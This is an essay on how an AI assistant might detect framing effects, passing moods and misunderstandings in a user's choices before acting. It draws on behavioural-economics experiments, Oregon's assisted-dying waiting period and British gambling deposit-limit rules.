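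Explaining a conflict more fully doesn't solve the problem, because, as Paul Slovic and Tversky noticed in 1974, the better an experimenter explains why answers should agree, the more pressure people feel to make them agree. When Slovic and Tversky gave students arguments for and against a standard principle of choice, the students rated the argument against it as more convincing, although on one of the two problems most of them made choices that followed it. Mara would probably feel more pressure than the students did, because she will go on working with the assistant and may want it to think well of her.

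### Rules that people endorse and then break

Economists have also studied whether people regard their own inconsistency as a mistake. They ask people which rules they want their choices to follow, so the inconsistency is between a general rule and a particular choice rather than between answers to two wordings.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 participants, mainly Ohio State undergraduates, descriptions of six rules. One was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is unavailable. For each rule, participants could either let it make a decision for them, with real money at stake, or decide themselves. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They accepted control rules, which required the opposite (such as switching to B when C is unavailable), only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just accepting every rule.

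Then they chose between gambles on which earlier participants had often broken the rules. They were no more likely to follow a rule if they had accepted it. They broke accepted rules 30% of the time and other rules 24% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted, the participants changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. The 47% is close to the 46.0% of conflicts that the Cornell students resolved.

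Later work suggests that the 47% figure is less general than it first appeared. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 participants, focused on the rule about A, B and C. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six: the rule about A, B and C and the rule against going round in circles. They suggest that the other rules may be too demanding for people to recognise a violation, even when someone points it out.

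Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favoured the rules, because nonsensical control rules could make the standard ones look better and participants reviewed only the rules they had accepted. So in their own experiment in Bonn, 237 participants considered four standard rules with no controls, then reviewed every relevant choice, whether or not it broke a rule. Acceptance fell to 61% on average. About a quarter of the 948 results (one for each participant and rule) were clear violations. In 70% of those, the participant rejected the rule and went on breaking it, which Herweg and colleagues classify as intentional. In the other 30%, the participant endorsed the rule and corrected the choice.

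Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers count. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For the rule against circular preferences, it fell from 73% to 43%.

"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. A participant who declined a rule, broke it, and then changed nothing during the review would count as violating it intentionally, though they might only have been tired. Herweg and colleagues reply that participants changed their minds about the rule in 29% of intentional violations, compared with 3% of mistakes. That supports their reading in those cases, but in the other 71% the participant's view of the rule did not change, which could reflect either conviction or inertia.

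If Mara kept both answers, she might have done so on purpose, missed the conflict between them, or wanted to end the conversation. Her assistant could find out only by asking her why.

### Discrepancies that survive a review

The retirement experiment compared two choices, but other discrepancies arise because people choose in one task and name a price in another, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student did. *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, 2002) reports a similar discrepancy with simple gambles for real money. It tested a standard prediction that people take risks for unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. Participants behaved as predicted when they priced the gambles, but when they chose between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its average payoff, their choices looked random and often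 went the opposite way.

The discrepancy remained when participants could review their prices and choices together and change any of them. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund suggest in the published version, *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010), that pricing is the more complicated task and that the extra mental effort may have made people's behaviour odder.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that people will sort out their answers once they see them together, but it does not directly contradict the Cornell results. The Cornell students read a sentence that connected the two answers for them. People who only review a price and a choice have to spot the conflict themselves, which is harder. Someone who would pay $6 for a gamble but takes a sure $5 over it, for example, has to connect those two answers before seeing anything to correct.

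Mara's assistant should therefore ask for the same kind of answer both times. If it asked her to choose between the two uses of the bequest and later asked how much each was worth to her, she could easily choose one, value the other more highly, and see nothing wrong with her answers.

### When a different answer is reasonable

A change of answer between framings is a sign that something is wrong only if the framings are really equivalent, as the check has so far assumed. The gambles in the Bonn experiment show how difficult equivalence can be to judge. In one of them, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100. One option paid €30 on 20 of the numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The alternative also paid €30 on 20 numbers, but €9 on 38 and nothing on 42. The first option has slightly better odds, and choosing the alternative breaks one of the standard rules. But on 20 of the numbers, the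 first option paid nothing and the alternative paid €30. Someone who would hate to find out that they had missed €30 might knowingly accept the slightly worse odds.

When the display showed which payments went with which numbers, 52% of participants broke this rule at least once. A separate group of 112 people saw only each option's payments and their odds, listed in order, and none of them broke it. The list may have made the better odds obvious, but it also left out which outcomes would occur together, and someone who fears regret needs to know that. Two descriptions can therefore give the same amounts and probabilities and still differ in something that matters to the person choosing.

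The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions often gives the listener information beyond their literal content. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full to begin with, and listeners notice this. A listener who responds differently to "half full" and "half empty" may therefore be reasoning well from what people usually mean.

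This explanation applies particularly well to questions asked by an assistant. If Mara's assistant described the plan in terms of the families who would miss out, she could reasonably suppose that it had found a problem, and she might change her answer because she trusts its judgement. The assistant can test for this by telling her that both descriptions come from the same figures and that neither reflects a concern about the plan. If her answers then agree, the earlier difference probably came from what she had read into the wording.

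The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects that would survive such a test. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that a person can know that two descriptions refer to the same thing and still reasonably value it differently under each. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail for Troy. Agamemnon can see the sacrifice as murdering his child or as obeying a goddess, and he knows it is both. Each description brings out a reason he can't dismiss, and Bermúdez thinks it isn't irrational for him to be drawn to the act under one description and horrified by it under the other.

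The obvious objection is that changing the description doesn't remove the reasons. Iphigenia dies even if Agamemnon thinks of sacrificing her as obedience, so he should weigh her death along with everything else under either description and reach one verdict. Bermúdez can answer that people often have no neutral description under which to weigh the reasons, because each reason has its full force only when they frame the situation in a particular way. He recommends deliberately moving between frames before deciding.

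I think Bermúdez is right that conflicting answers can come from a clear view of a hard choice, but this gives an assistant less freedom to act on either answer than it might seem. Agamemnon can hold both attitudes toward sacrificing Iphigenia, but he still has to choose whether to do it. The economist Robert Sugden goes further, denying that people's preferences need to cohere at all. Even so, someone has to decide whether to sign the lease, and if the assistant acts on Mara's answer to whichever description it happened to use last, she is no longer the one deciding.

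### Two true descriptions of Mara's plan

Suppose the assistant tells Mara that spending the bequest on wider reach would bring 50 new families into the scheme, and she approves the plan. Later it tells her, also truthfully, that the same plan would give nothing more to the 100 families the charity already serves, and she turns it down.

The two descriptions are not yet equivalent framings. In the disease problem, anyone can work out the number of deaths from the number of lives saved, but Mara can't work out from "50 new families" that 100 current families would get nothing more unless she already knows that the money won't cover both. If she didn't know, she changed her answer because she learned something. Her later answer would then be better informed but still incomplete, because the description that prompted it left out the 50 families who would gain.

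The assistant should therefore include both facts in both versions and change only their order. One version would say first that 50 new families would get parcels, then that the 100 current families would get nothing more. The other would start with the current families. If Mara now gives the same answer to both, her earlier answers conflicted because of what the descriptions left out.

Asking Mara once, with everything included, instead of comparing her answers to different wordings would not reveal that she was torn, which is worth knowing before she commits the charity to three years of rent. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did use a combined question, for choices about lives saved and lives lost. When people saw both descriptions together, the share choosing the risky option fell between the shares for each description alone. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and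 Tversky, who ran one of those studies, recommended the combined version as more helpful because it draws attention to the good and bad sides of the outcome.

If her answers still differ when both versions are complete, the assistant can show her both versions together and ask what changed. She might say she misread one and correct her answer. She might say the mention of current families sounded like a warning, and the assistant can tell her that it wasn't. Or she might say she feels she owes something to the families who already depend on her and also can't justify turning new ones away. In that case she has understood the plan, and a third wording would add nothing.

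She may then want an option the assistant never offered. If the costs divide evenly, £20,000 would feed 25 new families and the other £20,000 would pay for fuller parcels for 50 current families. That plan might not need larger premises.

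## Asking again after a delay

Mara's assistant can reword a question to test whether her answer depends on the phrasing, and ask it again to test whether her answer depends on the timing. It can ask again immediately, with "Are you sure you want to reach more families?", or wait until another day. These two checks catch different faults, even though the delayed one looks like a stronger version of the immediate one.

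An immediate confirmation catches slips. Mara may have tapped the wrong option or typed £40,000 when she meant £4,000, or the assistant may have misread her, and she can see on the screen that something is wrong. A mood is harder to catch, because the family Mara turned away that morning will still be on her mind three seconds later, and she will say she is sure. By Thursday the feeling may have faded, and she will have to answer from whatever is in her mind then. A delayed question can therefore also expose an answer she had little basis for.

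### Answers that people confirmed and later contradicted

Boerstler and colleagues ran both checks on the same people in the second of their two kidney studies. Participants decided which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, in 60 comparisons per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but the results include only the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the 600 comparisons.

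Three of the repeated comparisons in Study Two were easy. In one, Patient A would gain 20 years of life and Patient B only 5, and A had waited longer and had two elderly dependants. Almost everyone chose A. On these three comparisons, participants gave their own most frequent answer 99.0% to 99.6% of the time. The other three comparisons divided people. In the closest, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had a dependant, while the other would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. On these three, participants gave their most frequent answer 85.8% to 87.9% of the time on average, so about 13 in every 100 answers went against the person's usual choice. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

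After every choice in Study Two, a window showed the participant which patient was about to get the kidney, with two buttons, "Yes, continue" and "No, go back". Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on every repeated comparison, including those on which they were divided.

Participants had to press one of the buttons before moving on, so they had confirmed every answer that was later counted as unstable. An assistant that asked "are you sure?" and heard "yes" would have learned almost nothing about what the same person would say on another day.

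The two figures count different things, so they don't show that the window caught 2 errors and missed 13. A person who went back had looked at one answer and rejected it within seconds. An answer counted as unstable if it differed from the one the same person gave most often, over as many as 20 occasions. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without making a mistake either time, so the window would have no error to catch.

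The two checks also use different scales. The confirmation window let people reconsider one answer once. The nearest equivalent is to check whether two of a person's answers to the same controversial comparison differ. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that they would differ roughly one time in five, so the real gap between the two checks is wider than 2 against 13.

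It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the delay. Each repeated comparison appeared twice within a session as well as in every later one, and the stability scores pool all the repeats, so some of the contradictory answers were given minutes apart. Jenke and King's respondents changed 23% of their choices almost immediately, which suggests that asking again can reveal much of the instability without any wait, provided people don't recognise the question. Mara will recognise hers if it is repeated at once, because the assistant has only one question to ask. A delay can partly replace the other 59 comparisons by making the repeat harder to recognise.

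### Where answers changed, and for whom

On the controversial comparisons, participants took a median of 8 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 6 seconds over the rest, which suggests that they didn't contradict themselves because they were rushing. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, such as years gained or time on the waiting list, and used the weights to score both patients. Participants' answers were less stable when the two scores were closer.

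Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and changed more when the features were evenly split.

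They also asked whether people's way of deciding had changed, which the repeated comparisons alone can't show. For each participant and session, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features, then checked how far the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided participants at the median on both measures:

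| Group | Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 people | Steadier | Steadier | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| 49 people | Steadier | Less steady | The same, from a more complicated start |
| 55 people | Less steady | Steadier | Little; they went on using many features |
| 153 people | Less steady | Less steady | The weights they gave to features shifted a good deal |

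The people in the first two rows began with several considerations and ended up deciding mainly on one or two. Those in the last row are the most likely to have varied at random, since they used the most features, kept reweighting them, and answered faster than the 55 in the row above. Keswani and colleagues allow that some people in this last group may instead have judged each pair of patients afresh, without caring about following a consistent policy.

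A median split always classes half the people as unsteady, so we can't tell from the group sizes how common random answering is. The simplifiers changed their answers least, so simplification explains few of the contradictory answers, though it can explain why someone's fitted model drifted over two weeks.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

People who make the same kind of decision sixty times in a sitting may simplify because they have worked out what they care about and stopped being distracted by the rest. Their later answers would then be the better guide to what they want. Or they may get tired and look only at the first feature that matters to them, in which case their earlier answers, given when they were still reading everything, deserve more weight. Keswani and colleagues describe both possibilities and say that it's impossible to tell from the choices which is happening.

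One of their secondary results slightly favours the fatigue explanation. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched people's choices least well in the steadier groups, apparently because participants there still named features that seemed to have little effect on their choices. Someone who had decided that alcohol consumption was irrelevant would presumably stop listing it. But the difference was only just significant, and people are poor at reporting their own reasoning, so this is weak evidence.

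An assistant has an advantage over the researchers because it can ask why an answer changed. Suppose Mara says "reach more" on Monday and "fuller parcels" on Thursday. If she says she visited a household on Wednesday whose parcel had run out, her reason concerns the bequest. If she says she was in a rotten mood on Monday, that is a reason to disregard Monday's answer. If she can't say why, and didn't notice the change until the assistant mentioned it, the change is most likely noise.

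Mara learned something true about the parcels from the household visit, but it was also a single vivid afternoon, and the family she turned away on Monday was just as real. Her new answer could be a change of mind or only a second mood. To tell which, we would need to see whether it lasts. That means asking her at least a third time, and people will tolerate only so many repetitions.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both, or neither. A weighted combination is reasonable for a system that learns from thousands of choices and will make thousands more, but it makes no sense for one lease. Mara's assistant also can't simply follow her latest answer, because that answer may reflect her mood at the time.

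The assistant can treat the later answer as a reason to stop work before treating it as a reason to spend the money differently. Thursday's "fuller parcels" should stop all work towards the lease immediately, since the assistant no longer has an instruction it can rely on. It shouldn't yet commit the £40,000 to parcels either, because that answer is as new as Monday's was, and nobody has checked it. If Mara still wavers after explaining herself, she probably values the two uses of the money about equally, as did the participants whose answers changed most. She would then lose little, in her own view, by choosing either one, and the assistant can reasonably suggest the one that is easier to undo. The choice would still matter to the families. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about the kidney patients, to whom it matters a great deal which way an indifferent person chooses.

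### Waiting periods for assisted dying

Several American states make people wait between asking for help to die and getting it. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in effect since 1997, lets doctors prescribe a lethal dose of medication to adults they expect to die of an illness within six months. Jeanne (2023), Oregon's deputy state health officer, described the process to the Irish parliament in *Opening statement*. The patient makes two spoken requests 15 days apart, then a written one in front of two witnesses, and must be able to take the medication without help.

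Since 2020, patients have been exempt from the wait if they are likely to die within 15 days of the first request. Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the law, reports that 20% of patients received an exemption in 2020 and 29% in 2024. The Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026) reports 193 exemptions in 2025, or 30% of patients. Death with Dignity, a group that campaigns for such laws, records a failed attempt in 2025 to cut the 15-day wait to 7 days, and Oregon Right to Life described a bill from the same session as cutting it to 48 hours. Washington State shortened its wait from 15 days to 7, according to *Assisted Suicide States Safeguards*, a critical account by the American Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB).

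Oregon's figures do not directly show how many people change their minds. Doctors wrote 637 prescriptions in 2025. By late January 2026, the authority knew that 358 of those patients had died from taking the medication and that 100 had died of other causes without taking it. It did not know whether the other 179 had taken it. Among the 458 whose outcome was known, 22% never used the prescription.

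Those 100 people had already completed the process, though, including the wait unless they were exempt. Some may have changed their minds afterwards. Others may have died sooner than they expected, become too weak to take the medication, or wanted it only in case things got worse. The count begins when a doctor writes a prescription, so it leaves out people who asked once and changed their minds during the wait, as well as people who died during the wait still wanting the medication. The summary doesn't report the size of either group, but judging the waiting period requires both numbers, since the first measures its benefit and the second its harm.

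Among people who died from the medication in 2025, the median time from first request to death was 24 days. A 15-day wait would take up more than half of that time, which gives some idea of the burden of waiting.

Any delay can amount to a refusal, as it does for a patient with ten days to live who must wait fifteen. The exemption avoids this, but it also removes the check for the people closest to death, and there is some reason to think their wishes are less steady than most.

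### How steady end-of-life wishes are

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies in which 5,711 seriously ill patients answered questions about their care at least twice. The questions covered the overall aim of treatment (such as living longer or living comfortably), whether patients wanted treatments such as resuscitation, and where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer. Earlier reviews found these wishes fairly stable. Murali and colleagues attribute that finding to the reviews' reliance on studies that questioned patients only twice, a short time apart.

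The headline figure needs some care because the review counted a patient as unstable if they changed at all during a study. Studies with more interviews therefore had more chances to record a change. Suppose every patient has a 20% chance of switching at each interview after the first. A study with two interviews will find that 20% of patients are unstable, and a study with seven will find 74%, though the patients are equally changeable in both. Among the 15 better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of unstable patients. Murali and colleagues also used the highest estimate when a study gave several.

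The length of time between interviews had no clear effect. Each additional month was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 11. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out an effect, and they don't show whether waiting two weeks is better than waiting two days.

The individual studies give more detail about why people change their preferences. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Patients in psychological distress were more likely to switch in either direction. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive treatment. In another, patients with late-phase cancer seemed to change their goals more often than those in an earlier phase, though nobody tested whether the difference was due to chance. Murali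 and colleagues also mention a study outside their review in which terminally ill patients were asked about their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood.

Some wishes are much more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who rated the importance of six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. For five of the aims, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, at least 80% gave a stable rating. For extending life, only 61% did, and that aim also received the most "don't know" answers.

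A patient who asks to die, unlike one answering an interviewer's question, has raised the subject unprompted and may have planned around it for months. Bratman's account of intention suggests that such a request would persist longer than an interview answer. Still, the evidence suggests that waits of different lengths can reveal different changes. If the will to live can change within 12 hours, asking again after a day or two would reveal some of the swings. Changes that follow a hospital stay or a new understanding of the prognosis may take weeks to appear, and no fixed waiting period will reliably include them. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should rely less on wishes recorded in advance and prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes.

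### Limits that fall at once and rise after a day

Gambling regulators in Great Britain require a much shorter delay, and only when a customer wants to raise a deposit limit. Online gambling companies must let customers cap how much they can deposit over a day, a week or a month. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the rules in force from 30 September 2026. A customer who wants a higher limit must ask for it, wait at least 24 hours, and then actively confirm the request. Requests for a lower limit take effect immediately, barring a technical failure.

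The latest revision didn't change this part, which had the same wording in the previous version of the Gambling Commission's manual, *RTS 12*. CMS Law-Now's *Gambling White Paper Consultations* (2024) describes a 24-hour grace period that companies once had for applying reductions, which the Commission proposed to abolish. The Commission then made immediate reductions a requirement rather than guidance.

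This arrangement can be justified by what would happen if either answer were a passing mood, without knowing which one reflects what the customer really wants. A customer who lowers a limit on impulse has to wait a day to gamble more, while one who raises it on impulse can lose the rent. The usual defence is that the customer set the limit in a calm moment and wants to raise it in a heated one, which may often be true, but the rule doesn't depend on it. Comparing the consequences also supports treating Mara's two answers differently, by stopping the lease as soon as she says to but signing it only after she has said so twice.

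The safe option is harder to identify for Mara than for a gambler. Leaving the money in the bank seems cautious, but the families on the waiting list go without parcels in the meantime. An assistant that delayed every option except doing nothing would impose a preference for inaction that Mara may not share. Delaying one option but not the other is easiest to justify when only the delayed one is irreversible, as when a signed lease can't be undone but a discarded budget can be restored.

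Both the British and Oregon rules also treat silence as a refusal. A higher limit doesn't take effect unless the customer confirms it, and a patient who never makes the second request never gets the prescription. An assistant could easily make the mistake of treating silence as consent. "I'll sign on Friday unless you tell me not to" includes a delay, but it tests Mara's answer only if she happens to read the message. If her mood had passed and she had stopped thinking about the bequest, the assistant would still sign the lease based only on Monday's answer.

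### Choosing the length of the delay

A delay should last long enough for the suspected cause of a bad answer to go away. A slip of the finger needs no delay, and a mood may need a night or a few days. If Mara is likely to remember her first answer and repeat it, research on survey panels suggests the delay may have to last weeks, and an assistant will seldom have that long. If she is missing information, the assistant should wait until she has it. Her trustees meet in a month, so asking her the day after they meet would be more useful than asking every Monday until then.

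The time of the second question matters too. If Mara turns families away every Tuesday morning, she will be in the same mood when asked again exactly a week later, and her second answer will appear to confirm the first.

If the worry is a passing mood, a rough calculation shows how the other considerations trade off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "reach more" came from a mood, and that getting out of an unwanted lease would cost £12,000. The expected loss from signing at once is then £2,400. Suppose also that half of such moods pass each day, that Mara will correct her answer once her mood passes, and that each day of waiting costs the charity £100.

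| Days waited | Expected loss from a mood that hasn't passed | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £2,400 | £0 | £2,400 |
| 2 | £600 | £200 | £800 |
| 4 | £150 | £400 | £550 |
| 6 | £38 | £600 | £638 |

Four days is about right. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a mood, *L* the loss from acting on it, *h* the number of days in which half of moods pass, and *c* the cost of waiting a day, the total after *t* days is

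*pL* · 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *ct*,

which is smallest at

*t* = *h* · log₂(*pL* ln 2 / *hc*).

When the fraction in brackets is below 1, the assistant shouldn't wait. With these figures, that happens when the expected loss from a mood is below about £144, as it would be for most of what people ask assistants to do.

The best wait grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. If leaving the lease cost four times as much, it would rise from four days to six, because two more days cut the remaining risk to a quarter. The best wait depends far more on how long moods last than on how much is at stake. Higher stakes are a reason to make sure there is a delay, but only a weak reason to make it very long.

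All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured *h* for decisions like Mara's. The formula also assumes that she has a view for the delay to uncover. If she has none, she will have none on Friday either, and waiting longer will only produce another guess. Long delays also make a changed answer harder to interpret. A different answer after two days probably means that the first one was shaky, but after two months she may have lost a funder, gained a new trustee and visited thirty households, and her first answer may have been sound when she gave it.

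### What happens to the task in the meantime

Mara's assistant can continue most of its work on the bequest while it waits. It can compare premises, price fuller parcels, and find out whether the landlord would hold the building for a week or include a break clause. It should hold off on anything that would bind the charity or raise other people's hopes, such as signing the lease, paying a deposit, or telling families on the waiting list that they will soon have parcels.

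The assistant should also prepare both options to the same standard. If Mara comes back on Friday to a finished lease with a floor plan but only one line about parcels, she will find it easier to say "reach more" than she did on Monday, and her answer will partly reflect the assistant's week of work. Two short drafts of equal length would avoid this. Some of that work would be wasted, but the assistant's effort is usually less valuable than Mara's.

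The wording of Friday's question determines what it tests. "On Monday you chose to reach more families. Do you still want that?" works as a delayed confirmation window, because it reminds Mara of her answer and encourages her to be consistent. Oregon's second request and the gambler's confirmation work the same way, which suits their purpose of testing whether a person will persist with a particular request. To find out what Mara would say afresh, the assistant should repeat the original question word for word and not mention her earlier answer until she has replied. If it also changed the wording, it couldn't tell whether a new answer came from the delay or from the words.

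The assistant should tell Mara on Monday that it will ask again on Friday and what it will do before then, and it should let her cut the wait short. She may have good reasons to hurry that the assistant hasn't heard. If the landlord wants a decision by Wednesday, the assistant is in the same position as the Oregon doctor whose patient has ten days left, and waiting until Friday would amount to turning the building down on her behalf. It should tell her that she has less time than it would have liked and ask her to decide by Wednesday, after a night's sleep if possible.

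If she hasn't replied by the end of Friday, the lease stays unsigned. The assistant can remind her once and tell her when the landlord's offer runs out.

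## Showing what an answer would lead to

Rewording a question or repeating it later gives Mara no new information. If she wrongly believes that the charity could leave the new premises at a month's notice, she may answer "reach more" every time, however the question is worded. Her answer would be stable but based on a misunderstanding. To uncover the misunderstanding, her assistant has to show her what it would do if it acted on her answer.

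The assistant begins by turning the answer into actions, since nobody can simply "reach more". It then works out the main effects of those actions and what they would rule out, shows them to Mara, and asks whether her answer stands. Suppose the larger premises cost £8,000 a year to rent. The preview might look like this:

| | Reach more families | Fuller parcels |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant would do | Sign a three-year lease | Increase the weekly food order |
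| Where the £40,000 goes | £24,000 on rent, £16,000 on food | £40,000 on food |
| Who gains | 50 new families | The 100 current families |
| Who gets nothing more | The 100 current families | Families on the waiting list |
| What it rules out | Any other use of the bequest | A lease paid for by the bequest |
| Cost of stopping after a year | £12,000 | Nothing |

A preview can change what someone decides to do without changing their answer. Mara may look at this one and say yes, or she may notice that most of the money would go to a landlord and ask whether a church hall would lend the charity a room two mornings a week. In that case she would still want to reach more families, but no longer by signing a lease.

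If Mara switches because she didn't realise the lease was for three years, the assistant should work from her new answer. If she can't point to anything in the table that surprised her, she may only be wavering.

Decision aids for dementia care already show people what their answers would lead to. The review *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes videos that set out the goals of prolonging life, supporting function and improving comfort, and the treatments that fit each. Someone who chooses comfort can then see what that means for resuscitation or a hospital stay.

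### Three ways to choose badly

Economists have tried to work out which faults in a choice such a check could find. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew what the person valued and could optimise perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake. Someone may be right to take a shortcut to save effort, but an assistant that can easily do the calculations could still help them choose better.

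In their framework, a person picks an action *x* from a set of available actions *X*. With information *I*, each action leads to consequences *y* with probabilities *F*(*y* | *x*, *I*), and a function *u* ranks those distributions by what the person values. The best choice is the *x* that maximises *u*(*F*(· | *x*, *I*)). People can fall short of it in three ways:

- **Characterization failure.** The person thinks the options are *Z* when they are *X*, or that the probabilities are *G* when they are *F*. Mara might believe the lease is monthly, or not realise that she could split the money.
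- **Judgment failure.** The person ranks the consequences by some other function, *v*. Mara might count families because funders always ask for the number, although she cares more about how well each family eats.
- **Optimization failure.** The person understands the options and knows what they want, but doesn't find or pick the best one. Mara might compare only the first two buildings on a list of six.

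A preview mainly addresses characterization failure. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure. People often say that others drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. The evidence for this is usually that the drinkers don't know the risks or don't think of them, which is characterization failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact would prove them wrong. Likewise, if Mara understands that the 100 current families would get nothing more and still prefers the lease, her assistant has no grounds for telling her that she undervalues them.

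### What checking comprehension catches

Bernheim and colleagues tested several ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main one, 999 Americans each made 20 choices. Some were between a sure sum and a gamble on winning $30, with the sure sum $1 above or below the gamble's average payoff. Others were between scaled-down versions of those two options. The rest looked similar but involved no risk, because each option paid a fixed amount that participants had to calculate from a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. The researchers could assume that everyone wanted more money, so they could tell which of these riskless choices were wrong.

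Participants also filled in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it would pay. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do this just before each choice and others to do it after all their choices. In the choices without risk, people who filled in the tables first chose wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Some of that difference may have come from practice, because that group had also completed two sample tables, with corrections, before choosing.

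Working out the consequences hardly changed people's attitude to risk. When they chose between a sure sum and a gamble, they took the sure sum 74% of the time if they had filled in the tables first and 76% if they hadn't. So the exercise reduced errors where there was a right answer without much changing people's preference for safety, which is what a preview from Mara's assistant should do.

The tables were also a good but far from complete test of whether a choice was sound. Among people who filled them in before choosing, 97% of the choices without risk were right when both tables were correct, compared with 65% when either contained an error. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. Choices about risk have no right answer, so the researchers looked for reversals, in which someone took the gamble when the sure sum was $1 above its average payoff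 and refused it when the sure sum was $1 below. They found reversals in 6% of 1,614 pairs of choices, and only a quarter of these came with errors in the tables.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some people who calculated two payments correctly still took the smaller one because they didn't trust their arithmetic and avoided the option that needed it. They tested this with another 375 people, who were shown one payment and had to calculate the other. When the second option paid more, participants took it 93% of the time if they were shown its payment and 84% of the time if they had to calculate it. The difference was much smaller when the first option paid more.

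Mara's assistant should therefore finish the calculations for both options and present the results in the same form. If it gave an exact rent for the premises but said that fuller parcels would "depend on weekly demand", she might choose the lease because she could see what it cost.

Correcting a misunderstanding once may not be enough. People who got comprehension questions wrong were more likely to misdescribe the choices that followed, even though the experimenters had told them the right answers. So before signing anything, the assistant could ask Mara how long the charity would be bound and what leaving would cost. It would learn much less by asking "Do you understand the terms?", because someone who thinks the lease is monthly will also say yes.

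### What people mean when they say they are unsure

It would be quicker to skip the comprehension questions and ask Mara how confident she is. Bernheim and colleagues tried this too. They had 600 new participants make similar choices, rate their confidence, and then rate eight possible reasons for not being completely confident in the choices they felt least sure about. Four of the reasons, such as misreading the options or relying on a faulty shortcut, implied that they might have chosen badly. The other four didn't, and included finding the options almost equally good and not knowing how they would feel about the outcome.

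For choices about risk, a reason that implied a bad choice got the top rating only 22% of the time, compared with 87% for a reason that didn't, counting ties for both. Half the time, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. That doesn't imply a bad choice, because a person can be sure that a bet is worth taking and still be quite unsure of winning it.

For the choices without risk, reasons that implied a bad choice ranked first 52% of the time, so the same confidence rating meant different things in different tasks. A more precise question did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked another 349 people how certain they were that an option was their best decision given their preferences and the available information, such reasons still ranked first for 38% of the choices about risk.

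If Mara says she is "about 60% sure", she may mean that she doesn't understand the lease, that donations could fall next year, or that she likes both plans. Her assistant should ask which she means. Explaining the lease again would help only if she doesn't understand it.

### Setting an answer aside without replacing it

As with repeated answers, Bernheim and colleagues treat all of these methods as diagnostic tests that can exclude a choice but can't certify one. They start from everything a person has chosen and remove the choices that fail a test. The remaining choices serve as evidence of what the person values, although some may have faults that the tests weren't designed to detect. A test that misses many bad choices can still be useful, because researchers can add other tests. Rejecting many good choices does more harm, especially if a government uses the results to overrule people.

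In the experiment, 65% of the choices made with a faulty table were still right. People had reached them partly by luck, so Bernheim and colleagues would exclude them as evidence, but reversing them would have been absurd. If Mara turns out to think the lease is monthly, her assistant should set "reach more" aside, correct her, and ask again. It shouldn't infer that she wants fuller parcels, because she may sign once she has read the real terms.

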